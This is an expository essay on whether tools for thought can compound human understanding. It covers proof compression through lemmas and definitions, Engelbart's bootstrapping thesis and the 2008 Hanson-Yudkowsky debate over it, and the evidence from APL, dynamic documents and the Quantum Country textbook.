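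A fairer measure counts each part once. No element can depend on more than the whole library, which has about 464,000 elements. If they averaged 100 tokens, all of MathLib would come to about 46 million tokens, which is vastly smaller than 10¹⁰⁴. At five characters per token and one bit per character, reading it at 10 bits per second would take a little over three working years. Understanding it would take much longer.

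Whether nested definitions give people a compounding gain therefore depends on what one counts. When someone adds one well-chosen definition a week, the unwrapped length they can reach grows exponentially, while the number of distinct definitions they know grows by one a week.

Comprehension includes noticing when a result fails, which neither count fully measures. Suppose a theorem at depth 300 is wrong because of a mistake near the bottom. Someone who can tell at each level which reference to suspect has to read about 300 elements of 100 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens. The amount to read along one path grows in proportion to the depth, while the unwrapped length doubles at every level. Nesting therefore makes a mistake easier to trace than it would be in a long, flat argument, provided the person understands each level well enough to choose the right path.

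Much of the saving seems to come from lemmas and theorems rather than definitions in the narrow sense. Aksenov and colleagues found little compression when they kept only the definition-like elements as macros. Logicians have studied how much a lemma can shorten a proof for about 90 years, and their results don't depend on counting copies.

### How a lemma shortens a proof

Imagine a long row of dominoes. The first one falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. To prove that domino number 1,025 falls, someone could apply the rule 1,024 times. Or they could prove a few lemmas:

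- Whenever a domino falls, the one two places further on falls. (Apply the rule twice.)
- Whenever a domino falls, the one four places further on falls. (Apply the previous lemma twice.)
- Whenever a domino falls, the one eight places further on falls. (Apply the previous lemma twice.)

The tenth lemma in this series covers 1,024 places, so ten lemmas and one final step replace 1,024 steps. The 346th covers more than 10¹⁰⁴ places.

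Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in first-order logic, the standard logic for reasoning about individual objects. A mechanical procedure called cut elimination turns any proof that uses lemmas into one that doesn't. It restores the 1,024 steps of the domino proof. Each step concerns a different domino, so the long proof has no repeated lines to merge, and the lemmas save real work. But a reader of the short proof has grasped one idea about doubling, not 1,024 separate facts.

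People can shorten proofs even further by moving to a more expressive logic. Second-order logic lets them reason about properties of objects as well as objects, third-order logic about properties of properties, and so on. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) cites Kurt Gödel's 1936 paper on the length of proofs for the result that each move to a higher order can make proofs exponentially shorter, or more than exponentially.

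### A curious inference, worked

The American logician George Boolos gave a striking example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It has five assumptions about a function f and a property d. In ordinary number notation they are:

1. f(x, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2.
3. f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y)).
4. The number 1 has property d.
5. If x has property d, so does x + 1.

The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has property d. Since d passes from each number to the next, a proof could reach f(5, 5) one number at a time, but f(5, 5) is enormous. The value of f(1, 5) is 10, f(2, 5) is 32, and f(3, 5) is 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. f(4, n) and f(5, n) grow far faster still. Boolos showed that a first-order proof without cuts needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5), so nobody could write it down.

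The short proof depends on two definitions. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. N is the set of all numbers that belong to every inductive set, and is therefore inductive too. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. The numbers with property d form an inductive set, by assumptions 4 and 5. Everything in N therefore has property d, and it is enough to show that f(5, 5) is in N.
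2. Call row x closed if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Row 1 is closed, because it starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time, and adding 1 twice never leads out of N.
3. If row x is closed, so is row x + 1. The new row starts at 2, which is in N. Suppose f(x + 1, y) is in N. Because row x is closed, f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is in N as well, and by assumption 3 this is the next value, f(x + 1, y + 1). So the row never leaves N.
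4. Applying step 3 four times takes us from row 1 to row 5. Row 5 is closed and 5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is in N and has property d.

The proof uses the same short argument to get from each row to the next, however much faster the next row grows, and never computes a large value of f. The definition of N makes this possible. That definition needs second-order logic because it refers to every inductive set at once. The short proof also gives a reader a reason why the result holds, which the long one could not.

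Benzmüller and colleagues found that automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules, couldn't find this argument without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one for being inductive and one for f(x, y) being in N. With these, a prover called E found a proof of 45 inferences in 13.8 seconds and discovered the lemmas by itself. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E needed about 0.3 seconds.

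Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that such provers still generally don't introduce the definitions themselves, because their designers built them to avoid cuts. They add that allowing cuts in first-order logic would not be enough, because that logic can't express the lemma the proof needs. These provers are not language models, so the experiments don't show whether current AI systems could have invented the definitions.

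### How often such savings are available

Boolos designed his inference so that its proof could be shortened to an extreme degree, and nobody knows how common such inferences are. Barkeshli and colleagues point to an open problem in propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A Frege system is a textbook set of rules for that logic, and an Extended Frege system also lets people define abbreviations for long formulas. These definitions probably shorten some proofs by more than a polynomial amount, but nobody has proved this even for such a simple logic, after decades of work.

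In some cases definitions provably cannot help much. One example is the statement that a particular formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. People can state this briefly even when k is enormous, but Aksenov and colleagues cite results by the logician Pavel Pudlák showing that any proof of it within the system must be at least on the order of √k symbols long. If k is 10¹⁰⁴, that is around 10⁵² symbols, whatever definitions people use. People can escape this limit only by accepting stronger assumptions. A stronger system that can prove the first one consistent settles the statement for every k at once.

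### What a name costs

Every name has to earn its place. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a rule from computer science that compares the cost of a body of work before and after naming a pattern. The value of a name is

old cost − cost of the definition − cost of the rewritten work.

If a pattern of 50 tokens occurs 20 times, giving it a one-token name replaces 1,000 tokens with a 50-token definition and 20 uses of the name, which saves 930. If the pattern occurs only once, naming it adds one token. For a person, the calculation should also include the time it takes to learn the definition, which every newcomer to a field has to spend again.

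More names also make it harder to know which one to use. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the time to find a proof at roughly b^D, where D is the number of steps and b is the number of options at each step. With 10 options and 12 steps, a full search covers 10¹² possibilities. Suppose new definitions halve the number of steps to six. The search shrinks to 64 million possibilities if they raise the options at each step to 20, but it is back at 10¹² if they raise the options to 100. A growing vocabulary therefore has to come with some sense of which concepts matter where. Experts have that sense, but a list of definitions does not provide it.

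### Machines can use the same names

Like other notations, a definition that helps a person usually helps a machine too, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them. An AI system can use MathLib's 300 levels of definitions immediately, without years of study.

Machines can also invent names. Barkeshli and colleagues describe programs such as Dreamcoder and Lilo, which solve collections of programming problems and turn useful patterns that recur in the solutions into new definitions. Those definitions may not suit people, because different reasoners find different concepts useful. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine an advanced AI mathematician that finds a two-page account of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem perfectly adequate. Proof libraries already contain many definitions and proofs that people find trivial.

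The strongest reason for optimism is that machines have to use definitions too. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that even if AI agents were a billion times faster than people, they could not handle proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. At one bit per level, a billionfold speed advantage equals only about 30 levels of definitions. Anything the machines prove must therefore have a form compact enough for them to handle. But that form could still be a billion times too long for a person, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect the bandwidth of the human mind to be a bottleneck, because human mathematicians will always want to understand.

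The comparison then depends on how quickly each side adds levels. Suppose people add one level of useful definitions a year and machines add ten. After a decade, people have ten new levels and machines have a hundred. If each level doubles the unwrapped length, machines are ahead by a factor of 2⁹⁰ in that length. People's reach has also grown exponentially by this measure, but they have still fallen further behind. To keep pace, they would have to get faster at making and learning definitions, which requires tools that improve toolmaking.

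## Engelbart's bootstrapping thesis and the dispute over its record

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, had a plan for tools that would improve toolmaking. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) proposed giving each person a screen, a keyboard and the minute-by-minute help of a computer. Programmers would be the first users, because better programming would lead to better tools for everyone else. He advised taking the quickest gains first and using them to pursue the next ones.

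Engelbart saw no reason why the gains should be smaller than those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. A passenger jet is perhaps a hundred times as fast as a horse. If machine capability doubles every four months, it would match a hundredfold gain in human reach in just over two years. Passenger jets have also become no faster since 1962. Taken literally, the comparison describes a large constant-factor gain, but Engelbart argued that each gain would help produce further gains.

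### A person together with their tools

Engelbart accepted that people take in information and act on it through limited channels, and that the mind moves in small steps. People solve large problems because their culture gives them ways to break those problems into steps small enough to take.

Engelbart sorted these aids into four kinds. Artifacts are physical objects, such as pencils and computers. Language includes concepts as well as the words and symbols for them. Methodology is how someone organises their work, and training makes them skilled enough to use the rest. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. In long multiplication, for example, the pencil is an artifact, the digits are language, the column method is methodology, and school provides the training. Giving someone a new artifact without changing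 the rest may achieve very little.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had used the term "intelligence amplifier", and Engelbart at first rejected it because he didn't expect to make people themselves more intelligent. He later accepted it because the whole system shows more intelligence than an unaided person. Engelbart took the idea of a machine for following trails of thought from Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. Bush's 1945 article in The Atlantic imagined the memex, a desk that would hold a person's books and letters on microfilm and let them link any two items. Engelbart quoted the article at length, and his laboratory later built such links on a computer.

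### How one change spreads

People build complicated abilities out of simpler ones. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, composing and typing, and each of these involves simpler skills. Engelbart argued that a change low in this hierarchy can reorganise everything above it.

His main example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. When a writer passes the reader over a line of an old draft, the machine types a copy. Writers can then put thoughts down in any order and assemble a new draft from the pieces. Because changing a record takes so little effort, they can also keep special files that all their current work draws on and adds to. Those files make more complex ways of working practical. Changes can also spread downwards, when a new way of working gives people a use for a simpler ability that had no value before.

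People now have this ability, though unevenly. Dercuano's *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"* is by a programmer who can easily produce typeset documents full of equations and simulations, which Engelbart's whole team could not have done in 1962. But to quote one document in another, the programmer often has to retype the passage by hand because the document viewer handles copying badly.

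Engelbart also pointed out that organising work draws on the same limited attention as doing it. He compared a person to a network of contractors who all plan, delegate and supervise, except that one person has to do the thinking for all of them. A computer that helped only with this supervision would still free attention for the work itself.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart suspected that the way people handle symbols on paper affects their language and thinking. He called this the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. The hypothesis was hard to test by giving people a better pencil, so Engelbart made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick. He then timed how long it took to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." The times come from *Augmenting Human Intellect*,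 and the speeds are calculated from the sentence's 55 characters.

| Method | Seconds | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 7.9 |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 | 2.8 |
| Brick pencil | 65 | 0.8 |
| Brick pencil, large letters | 42 | 1.3 |

Removing the brick from the pencil made writing about three times as fast, and the typewriter made it nearly three times as fast again. English carries about one bit per character, so the typewriter was already close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister found for human throughput. Beyond that rate, the brain is the limit and a better keyboard can add little. The experiment therefore measures a constant-factor gain, and its evidence is a single sentence.

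Engelbart cared more about what a civilisation with only brick pencils would have been like. He thought its records would probably have taken a very different form. He also expected that the effort of writing would have discouraged people from setting out long arguments and experimenting with sophisticated concepts, so they would have ended up with different ideas. This is plausible, but the timings don't test it, and he claimed only that the exercise gave his hypothesis "a little intuitive substantiation".

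### From one improvement to a loop

According to Engelbart, most people who considered using computers to aid thinking imagined only a "one-pass improvement". The computer would make some task faster, and that would be all. He expected a loop:

1. Better artifacts let people rearrange and display symbols more easily.
2. With better displays, people form better concepts and understand more.
3. With better understanding, they can organise more complex ways of handling symbols.
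4. These make it easier still to rearrange and display symbols, which leads back to step 2.

The machinery alone can deliver step 1. Step 2 is the doubtful one, because it requires better displays to improve thinking itself.

Engelbart later applied the same idea to organisations, dividing their work into three levels. A-level work is whatever the organisation exists to do, such as treating patients in a hospital. B-level work improves A-level work, for example by introducing a better system of medical records. C-level work improves how the hospital chooses, tests and introduces such systems. Since many organisations need the same help with C-level work, he wanted them to share it. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Building Blocks for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* calls groups that do this "networked improvement communities" when they try out their own tools and methods on themselves.

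The three levels produce exponential growth only if the people at the top use the improvements to do their own work better, a loop Engelbart called bootstrapping. Without that loop, quality rises in a straight line if B-level staff improve the hospital's work by the same amount every year. If C-level staff also increase that yearly amount at a steady pace, quality rises with the square of time, and a fourth level would make it rise with the cube. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes the expected result of bootstrapping as "compound returns", because an organisation that gets better at solving problems also gets better at improving itself.

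### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation makes the claim exact. Let T be the quality of people's tools (not the number of months, as in the earlier formula). Suppose that

dT/dt = a × T^φ.

The left side of the equation is the rate at which the tools improve. The number a sets the initial pace and depends on how many people are making tools and how hard they work. The exponent φ is the strength of the feedback, so if tools become 1% better, the pace of improvement rises by about φ%.

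Better tools raise φ by speeding up toolmaking. But the remaining improvements may be harder to find, which would lower φ. Falling research productivity in many fields suggests this, and Engelbart's advice to take the quickest gains first implies that later ones will take more effort.

Suppose T starts at 1 and a is 0.1 per year, so tools initially improve by about 10% a year. The table shows T for four values of φ.

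| φ | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 400 | no value |

When φ is 0, better tools don't help toolmaking, and T grows linearly. When φ is 0.5, T never stops growing, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. When φ is 1, T doubles about every seven years. When φ is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, and T becomes infinite after 20 years. Nothing real can become infinite, so some other limit would have to slow its growth first.

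Engelbart's thesis requires φ to be at least 1, because below that a fixed group of toolmakers falls ever further behind exponential growth. At φ = 1, people keep pace with machines only if a is also large enough. If machine capability doubles every four months, a would have to be about 2.1 per year, 21 times the value in the table. If φ stays above 1, human tools eventually overtake any exponential growth, even if they improve slowly at first.

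A growing workforce can make weak feedback look strong. If φ is only 0.5 but the number of toolmakers doubles every ten years, T doubles every five years in the long run, which looks like compounding. But this exponential growth depends on a steady supply of new toolmakers and stops when their number levels off.

### What the laboratory built with its own system

From the mid-1960s Engelbart ran a laboratory at SRI to put the plan into practice. The Computer History Museum credits much of its funding to Bob Taylor, who supported the work first from NASA and then from ARPA, the US military's research agency. The team built the oN-Line System, or NLS, which let people write, link and rearrange text on a screen. Each workstation had a display, a keyboard, a mouse and a small handset with five keys pressed in combinations.

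The team chose the mouse by experiment. They timed people selecting items on a screen with several devices, including a light pen, a joystick and a knee-operated control. They also measured how long people took to move their hands back to the keyboard, which mattered more than expected. The mouse performed better than the other devices.

The researchers used NLS for their own programming and writing, so they were the first to run into its faults and could fix them. They also wrote a compiler-compiler, a program that helps build translators for new programming languages, and used it to make the languages in which they wrote NLS. The trade magazine Electronic Design (1969) reported that the team was steadily removing annoyances and restructuring its languages, programs and hardware, and called this "a form of intellectual bootstrapping".

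In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to about 1,000 people in San Francisco. They watched him edit text with a mouse, follow links between documents and work by video with colleagues at the laboratory. At the time, most programmers still used punched cards for tasks such as tabulating census data, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future*. Irby, who later joined the laboratory, remembers in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he arrived with no idea what to expect and was "completely blown away".

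The group lost its lead. During the 1970s several members left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where designers combined the mouse with a simpler style of computing that later spread through Apple's and Microsoft's products. Engelbart's funding ended, and SRI sold NLS to Tymshare, a computer services company. In the Doug Engelbart Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, his daughter Christina maintains that the innovation stopped only when the money ran out. She suspects that sponsors had come to prefer rival approaches, such as personal computers, office automation and artificial intelligence. She is sympathetic to her father, but the loss of funding is not in doubt.

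The article *Douglas Carl Engelbart* concludes that the computer industry spent 20 years implementing ideas Engelbart had first demonstrated in the 1960s, while mostly ignoring his larger vision. The mouse and links became universal, but the five-key handset, which required training, did not, and few organisations adopted his method of self-improvement.

### The dispute of 2008

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a self-improving AI could suddenly outrun the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools would rapidly improve one another until the company was far ahead of everyone else. He wrote that Engelbart had come closest to doing this. Engelbart had recognised soon after the computer appeared that computer tools could improve one another, had foreseen many of those tools in detail and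 had led a skilled team for years. Hanson argued that no takeoff occurred even though conditions could hardly have been better for one. He also credited Engelbart with never having claimed that his team would take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that the feedback had been too weak. A computer might give people a 10% advantage on various problems, including some in computing, but much of the work remained as hard as before, and tools like the mouse did not design better tools themselves. Others could also easily copy much of the knowledge, so the team could not keep its benefits to itself.

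Yudkowsky described the feedback with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear chain reactions, which measures how much further improvement each improvement sets off. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) makes itself 20% faster. If it uses the extra speed to search for more savings, it might gain another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. The total never exceeds 25%, because k is only 0.2. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's team lacked a way to improve the brain itself. He wrote that the outcome might have been very different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

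Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one without them, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only the gains people could reinvest in making better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor that doesn't require one.

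The 10% figure implies a very low φ. If computers made people ten times as capable in general but sped up toolmaking by only 10%, φ would be log(1.1)/log(10), or about 0.04. This seems much too low for computing as a whole, since nobody could lay out a modern processor, with its billions of transistors, by hand. Yudkowsky's argument about the mouse is more convincing, but it concerns one tool. Removing any single definition from a mathematical library might do little harm, but removing all of them would make most of the library unreadable. Each computer tool could likewise matter little by itself even if the whole collection compounds.

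Several commenters thought Engelbart was right, because computers help people design better computers, editors help them write better editors, and each helps improve the other. They saw the whole computer industry as the compounding he predicted, and thought the only reason he didn't profit from it was that most of the inventors worked elsewhere. One of them added that getting from the mouse to Windows XP also took factories, money, tens of thousands of hours of skilled labour and a few brilliant ideas, so each generation of tools made the next easier to build but wasn't enough to produce it. Another commenter objected that a much better editor depends mainly on better concepts, which nobody knew how to automate.

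### What follows if the brain stays outside the loop

Amdahl's formula, which describes how an unimproved part of a task limits the speed of the whole, makes the last objection more precise. Suppose that finding new concepts takes 20% of the work of making a tool, that no tool speeds it up, and that tools speed up the other 80% in proportion to their quality. Suppose also that every improvement takes the same amount of work. Toolmaking is then about 3.6 times as fast when tools are ten times as good as at the start, and about 4.8 times as fast when they are a hundred times as good. It can never be more than five times as fast.

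In this model, φ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.29 when T is 10 and 0.04 when T is 100. Early users would see toolmaking speed up almost in step with their tools and might reasonably expect this to continue. The feedback would then fade as the human part took up most of the time. This fits Engelbart's history fairly well, but the 20% is invented, and the model assumes that tools don't speed up the human part, which Engelbart denied. In step 2 of his loop, better tools also speed up the search for concepts. If they do, the human part shrinks along with the rest, and φ can stay high.

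The notation of calculus clearly made thinking easier, and the engineers who design tools use it constantly, so the human part of the bootstrapping loop is not completely fixed. It is much less clear whether such gains come regularly enough to sustain the loop.

Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be so much more autonomous than a team improving its own tools. One answer is that the AI might take over the human part by supplying the concepts as well as the tools. METR estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from using its own AI in research, which suggests that part of this self-improvement loop is already running. But the loop would improve human understanding only if the AI expressed its concepts in a form that people could learn.

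Removing people from the loop does not guarantee that improvements will compound either. Yudkowsky's own example was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could revise those rules, including the ones that governed revision. It designed fleets that won a championship at the war game Traveller. But even with Lenat weeding out bad rules, its improvements eventually stopped leading to further improvements. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract insight that shows where to look next.

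### What the record can decide

The laboratory's history counts against fast compounding in a small group. With a at 0.5 per year, ten years of work would have made the group's tools almost 150 times as good if φ had been 1, and 12 times as good if φ had been 0.5. Nothing in accounts of the laboratory suggests a 150-fold improvement.

The history provides little evidence for or against slower compounding. In the table above, the values after ten years are 2.3 for φ = 0.5 and 2.7 for φ = 1. Detecting such a small difference would have required records of how long comparable improvements to NLS took in, say, 1966 and 1974. The Doug Engelbart Institute credits bootstrapping with a faster learning curve and more innovations than probably any other computer laboratory has produced, but it gives no such measurements. A count of inventions also can't show whether they came from good feedback or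 good researchers.

The loss of funding makes the group's final years hard to interpret. Cutting staff lowers a and leaves φ unchanged, so even a group with strong feedback would slow down. Sponsors can misjudge research, and, as Yudkowsky noted, other companies could copy the results without paying for them, so the group could have had trouble finding sponsors even if it was rapidly getting better at its work. Its most famous inventions had all appeared by 1968, which looks more like an early burst than steady acceleration, although a first demonstration also tends to attract more attention than later refinements.

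The computer industry's record is far longer, and its growth was certainly exponential for decades. But the number of people and the amount of money in the industry grew enormously over the same period, so φ could have been well below 1. The growth is also easiest to see in processor speed and storage, whereas Engelbart's goal was for people to understand complex problems better, and understanding does not grow in proportion to computer speed.

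Hanson's case therefore makes it less likely that a small team can get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, and the commenters are right that computer tools have helped people make better computers. Neither point shows that understanding compounds. On that question, Yudkowsky's explanation seems the most plausible of the three because he identifies the step the laboratory never measured, but his 10% was a guess. Testing his explanation would require comparing how well people understand difficult material with and without the tools, then checking whether those who understood more went on to make better tools.

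## What tools for thought have delivered since Engelbart

Quantum Country, an online textbook, is the only one of the best-known tools for thought since Engelbart's that has come with much data about its users, and the data concern what people remember more than what they understand. The evidence for the others consists of worked examples, their makers' opinions, and whether people adopted them. The main sign that any of these tools brought a compounding gain is what people went on to build with it.

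### A notation that a computer can run

Kenneth Iverson, a Canadian mathematician, devised a notation for writing and teaching that became the programming language APL only after several years of use. In his Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, Iverson (1979) argued for a single language that combined the advantages of mathematical notation and programming languages. Mathematical notation is brief and helps people reason, but its meaning changes with the topic and the author. Programming languages are unambiguous and computers can run them, but few people at the time used them to think.

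In APL, ⍳5 is the list 1 2 3 4 5, and +/ adds up a list, so +/⍳5 is 15. Adding the list to its reverse gives 6 6 6 6 6. These numbers add up to 5 × 6, which is twice the sum of the original list. The same steps with N in place of 5 give the formula for the sum, N(N + 1)/2. A reader who doubts any step can run it with another number.

Iverson also wanted a notation to be suggestive, meaning that an expression for one problem should hint at useful expressions for others. His best example is the dot, which combines two functions. The table shows it applied to the lists P = 2 3 5 and Q = 2 1 2.

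| Expression | Calculation | Result | One use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P +.× Q | 2×2 + 3×1 + 5×2 | 17 | Total cost, from prices and quantities |
| P ×.* Q | 2² × 3¹ × 5² | 300 | A number, from its prime factors and their powers |
| P ⌊.+ Q | Smallest of 2+2, 3+1 and 5+2 | 4 | Shortest route through one of three stops |

Someone who knows ten functions of two arguments can combine them in a hundred ways with the dot in Iverson's notation, though many of the combinations will be useless. Iverson wrote that a notation becomes more useful as it covers more topics, but less useful as its vocabulary and grammar grow. Adding a name to a mathematical library involves the same trade-off.

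APL did lead to another tool, J, which Iverson later designed as its successor. The programmer Hillel Wayne, in *J Notation as a Tool of Thought*, finds most of the mathematics in Iverson's lecture irrelevant to programming but agrees that changing how people describe programs changes how they think about them. But Iverson argued by example and reported no comparison between users of APL and users of ordinary notation.

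### Documents that readers can operate

Alan Kay, who worked on personal computers at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in the 1970s, wanted to create a medium instead of a set of tools. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019), two researchers who design such systems, explain the difference with the drawing program Adobe Illustrator. Each of its commands is a tool, but together they form a setting in which a designer can have ideas that no single command would prompt. Kay predicted that using personal computers would "change the thought patterns of an entire civilization". He has since claimed in talks that the real computer revolution hasn't happened yet.

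Bret Victor, a former Apple designer, moved tools for thought from the screen to physical objects. At Dynamicland, his laboratory in California, cameras and projectors turn sheets of paper on a table into working programs that several people can rearrange together. Matuschak and Nielsen cite Dynamicland's rapid progress as a sign that many powerful tools remain undiscovered, but they give no figures for that progress.

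Their clearest example of a dynamic document is an essay about wealth by the computer scientist Peter Norvig. He wrote it as a Jupyter notebook, which mixes text with code the reader can run. In the code, simulated people meet in pairs and trade. In one simple version, they pool their money and divide it at random. Norvig's results suggest that the long-run distribution of wealth depends heavily on the rules of exchange and only a little on the starting distribution. A sceptical reader can look for a counterexample by changing a line or two of code, whereas with a printed article they would first have to master the mathematics. The notebook therefore helps readers adapt a result and notice when it fails, which are two parts of comprehension. Norvig's readers were not tested, so how much it helps is unknown.

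Matuschak and Nielsen are more critical of Logo, a programming language that the mathematician Seymour Papert helped create so that children could learn mathematics by immersion. Logo was meant to convey differential geometry, among other subjects, but they know of no professional in that field who uses it for serious work. They suspect that it leaves out the most important ideas, and argue that good tools mostly come from people doing original work on problems they care about. Professional use is a severe test for a teaching tool, which can help beginners without being useful to experts, but it is a fairer test of whether improvements in tools compound. If a tool's makers never need it for their own work, improving it doesn't directly help them make the next one faster.

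### A textbook that keeps asking questions

In 2019 Matuschak and Nielsen published Quantum Country, an introduction to quantum computing. Its first chapter contains 112 short questions, which readers answer as they read. They later get emails inviting them to answer the questions again. The gap before the next review grows with each correct answer, from five days to two weeks, then a month, and eventually four months or more, and shrinks after a wrong one. Matuschak and Nielsen call this combination of text and scheduled questions a mnemonic medium.

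After six rounds of review, readers had gone an average of about 54 days between successful answers to a question. The reviews took about 95 minutes in total, adding roughly 40% to the four hours or so it takes to read the chapter. Matuschak later reported similar figures in *How Might We Learn?* (2024). After about an hour and a half of practice, the median reader could go more than two months without review and still answer at least 90% of the questions.

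These figures describe readers who kept coming back, and they might have remembered a lot anyway. In a small early trial, 25 readers had their review of eight questions delayed, while 16 others stayed on the normal schedule. After two weeks, the delayed group's accuracy had fallen from 91% to 87%, while the other group's had risen from 89% to 96%. The delayed group's drop could easily be chance, but the final nine-point difference between the groups is harder to attribute to chance.

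A larger experiment in 2020 withheld nine questions from some readers for a month. When these readers were then asked the questions, most missed three or more, and about a third missed at least five, according to Matuschak's working note. Readers who practised while reading and again a week later did far better, with at least 90% answering each question correctly. The extra round took less than a minute, and even the quarter of readers who had struggled most with the chapter did quite well after it.

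The result seems to reflect practice more than forgetting. In another note, he reports that the median reader knew five of the nine answers after five days and six after a month. Many readers may never have properly learned the answers they missed, or practising the other questions may have helped them.

Matuschak and Nielsen also claim that extra review brings exponential returns. The recorded gap between successful answers did grow exponentially, but it couldn't exceed the gap set by the software, which also grew exponentially. They acknowledge that the curve might have started high if the first gap had been two months. A 2021 randomised trial tested different gaps. The table covers readers who had answered correctly both while reading and at their first review, with figures from *Quantum Country users seem to forget most prompts quite slowly*.

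| First gap | Second gap | Readers | Correct after the second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 37 | 96% |
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 10 | 93% |
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 38 | 94% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 16 | 96% |

Many of the questions were easy, and people who return after a long gap are probably more conscientious than average. But the table shows little evidence that these readers needed the early reviews, so the schedule probably accounts for some of the exponential growth.

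Whether readers understood more is much less clear. In *Towards impact through intimacy in my memory system research* (2022), Matuschak wrote that he had run many experiments on recall but knew little about how deeply readers understood the material or whether they could use it. Trials in university courses taught him little because few students took part seriously. In his own practice, he sometimes recognises the wording of a question and gives the answer without thinking. *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory* reports no evidence that the effect on recall extends to other subjects, and readers of several non-technical essays in the same format answered far fewer questions correctly.

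### Whether memories build on one another

Suppose the gaps keep doubling after four months. Eleven successful reviews would then preserve an answer for just over 42 years. At six seconds each, the average on Quantum Country, they would take 66 seconds. This is remarkably cheap, though it goes far beyond any period the designers have tested. Ten minutes of practice a day, which is what Matuschak does, would then sustain about nine new questions a day, or 3,300 a year. (He says that ten minutes lets him add up to about 40 a day, but at six seconds per review he couldn't keep that up for long.)

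The number of remembered answers therefore grows at a constant rate. Matuschak and Nielsen mention research from the 1970s which found that chess masters recognise between 25,000 and 100,000 patterns, each of which they treat as one chunk. If each question supplied a chunk as useful as one of those patterns, which is a generous assumption, learning as many would take between seven and a half and 30 years. Someone who practised for an hour a day would learn them six times as fast, but still at a constant rate.

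For gains to compound, old memories would have to make new learning faster. Matuschak argues in *The mnemonic medium is particularly valuable for platform knowledge* that the practice is most valuable for material that much other material depends on, because people may need to be fluent in the basics before they can learn complex ideas at all. This is plausible and fits what is known about chunks and working memory. The direct evidence is a handful of comments he collected in *What's the big-picture impact of the mnemonic medium on readers?* after emailing 106 of the most persistent readers. One reader found later quantum computing classes easier. Another discovered a simpler design while trying to translate an ordinary adding circuit into a quantum one. Nobody has measured whether Quantum Country's readers learn their next subject faster than other people.

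### Expensive to invent and cheap to copy

Matuschak and Nielsen think that new tools for thought are rare because inventing one doesn't pay. Adobe, for example, spent heavily on developing Illustrator. Sketch then copied many of its best features and took some of its customers, and Figma did the same to both. Neither Sketch nor Figma needed to invest much in research. A new way of representing ideas is close to a public good, because others can use it without paying the person who produced it. Companies therefore invest less in such tools than their value to society would justify.

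Video game companies face the same copying but invest in new interfaces anyway, because most games earn their money within a few months. A tool for thought takes much longer to master, so its maker can't rely on quick sales. Patents don't solve the problem either, because a competitor can usually vary a software idea enough to avoid one, and owners of vague patents sue the companies that actually developed the ideas.

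The argument explains why few people are paid to do this work, but Matuschak and Nielsen don't estimate how much of it goes undone, and they admit that copying has some cost. In the equation for bootstrapping, underinvestment lowers a, the initial pace of toolmaking. Free copying could even raise φ, the strength of the feedback, because every toolmaker can start from the best ideas available. Programmers' tools support this reading. Matuschak and Nielsen consider them an exception where toolmaking and discovery reinforce each other well, because many of the toolmakers are also researchers who need the tools and share their work as part of the job or as a hobby.

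*How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* finds such tools rare partly because it holds them to a very high standard. It expresses disappointment that computers have changed thinking less than language and writing did. In a response with the same title, the hypertext designer Mark Bernstein objects that this is the wrong comparison and that even Engelbart never claimed so much. But the high standard may be the relevant one for keeping pace with machines, since improvements the size of a better drawing program would have to arrive very often.

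### Tools that leave the thinking to the user

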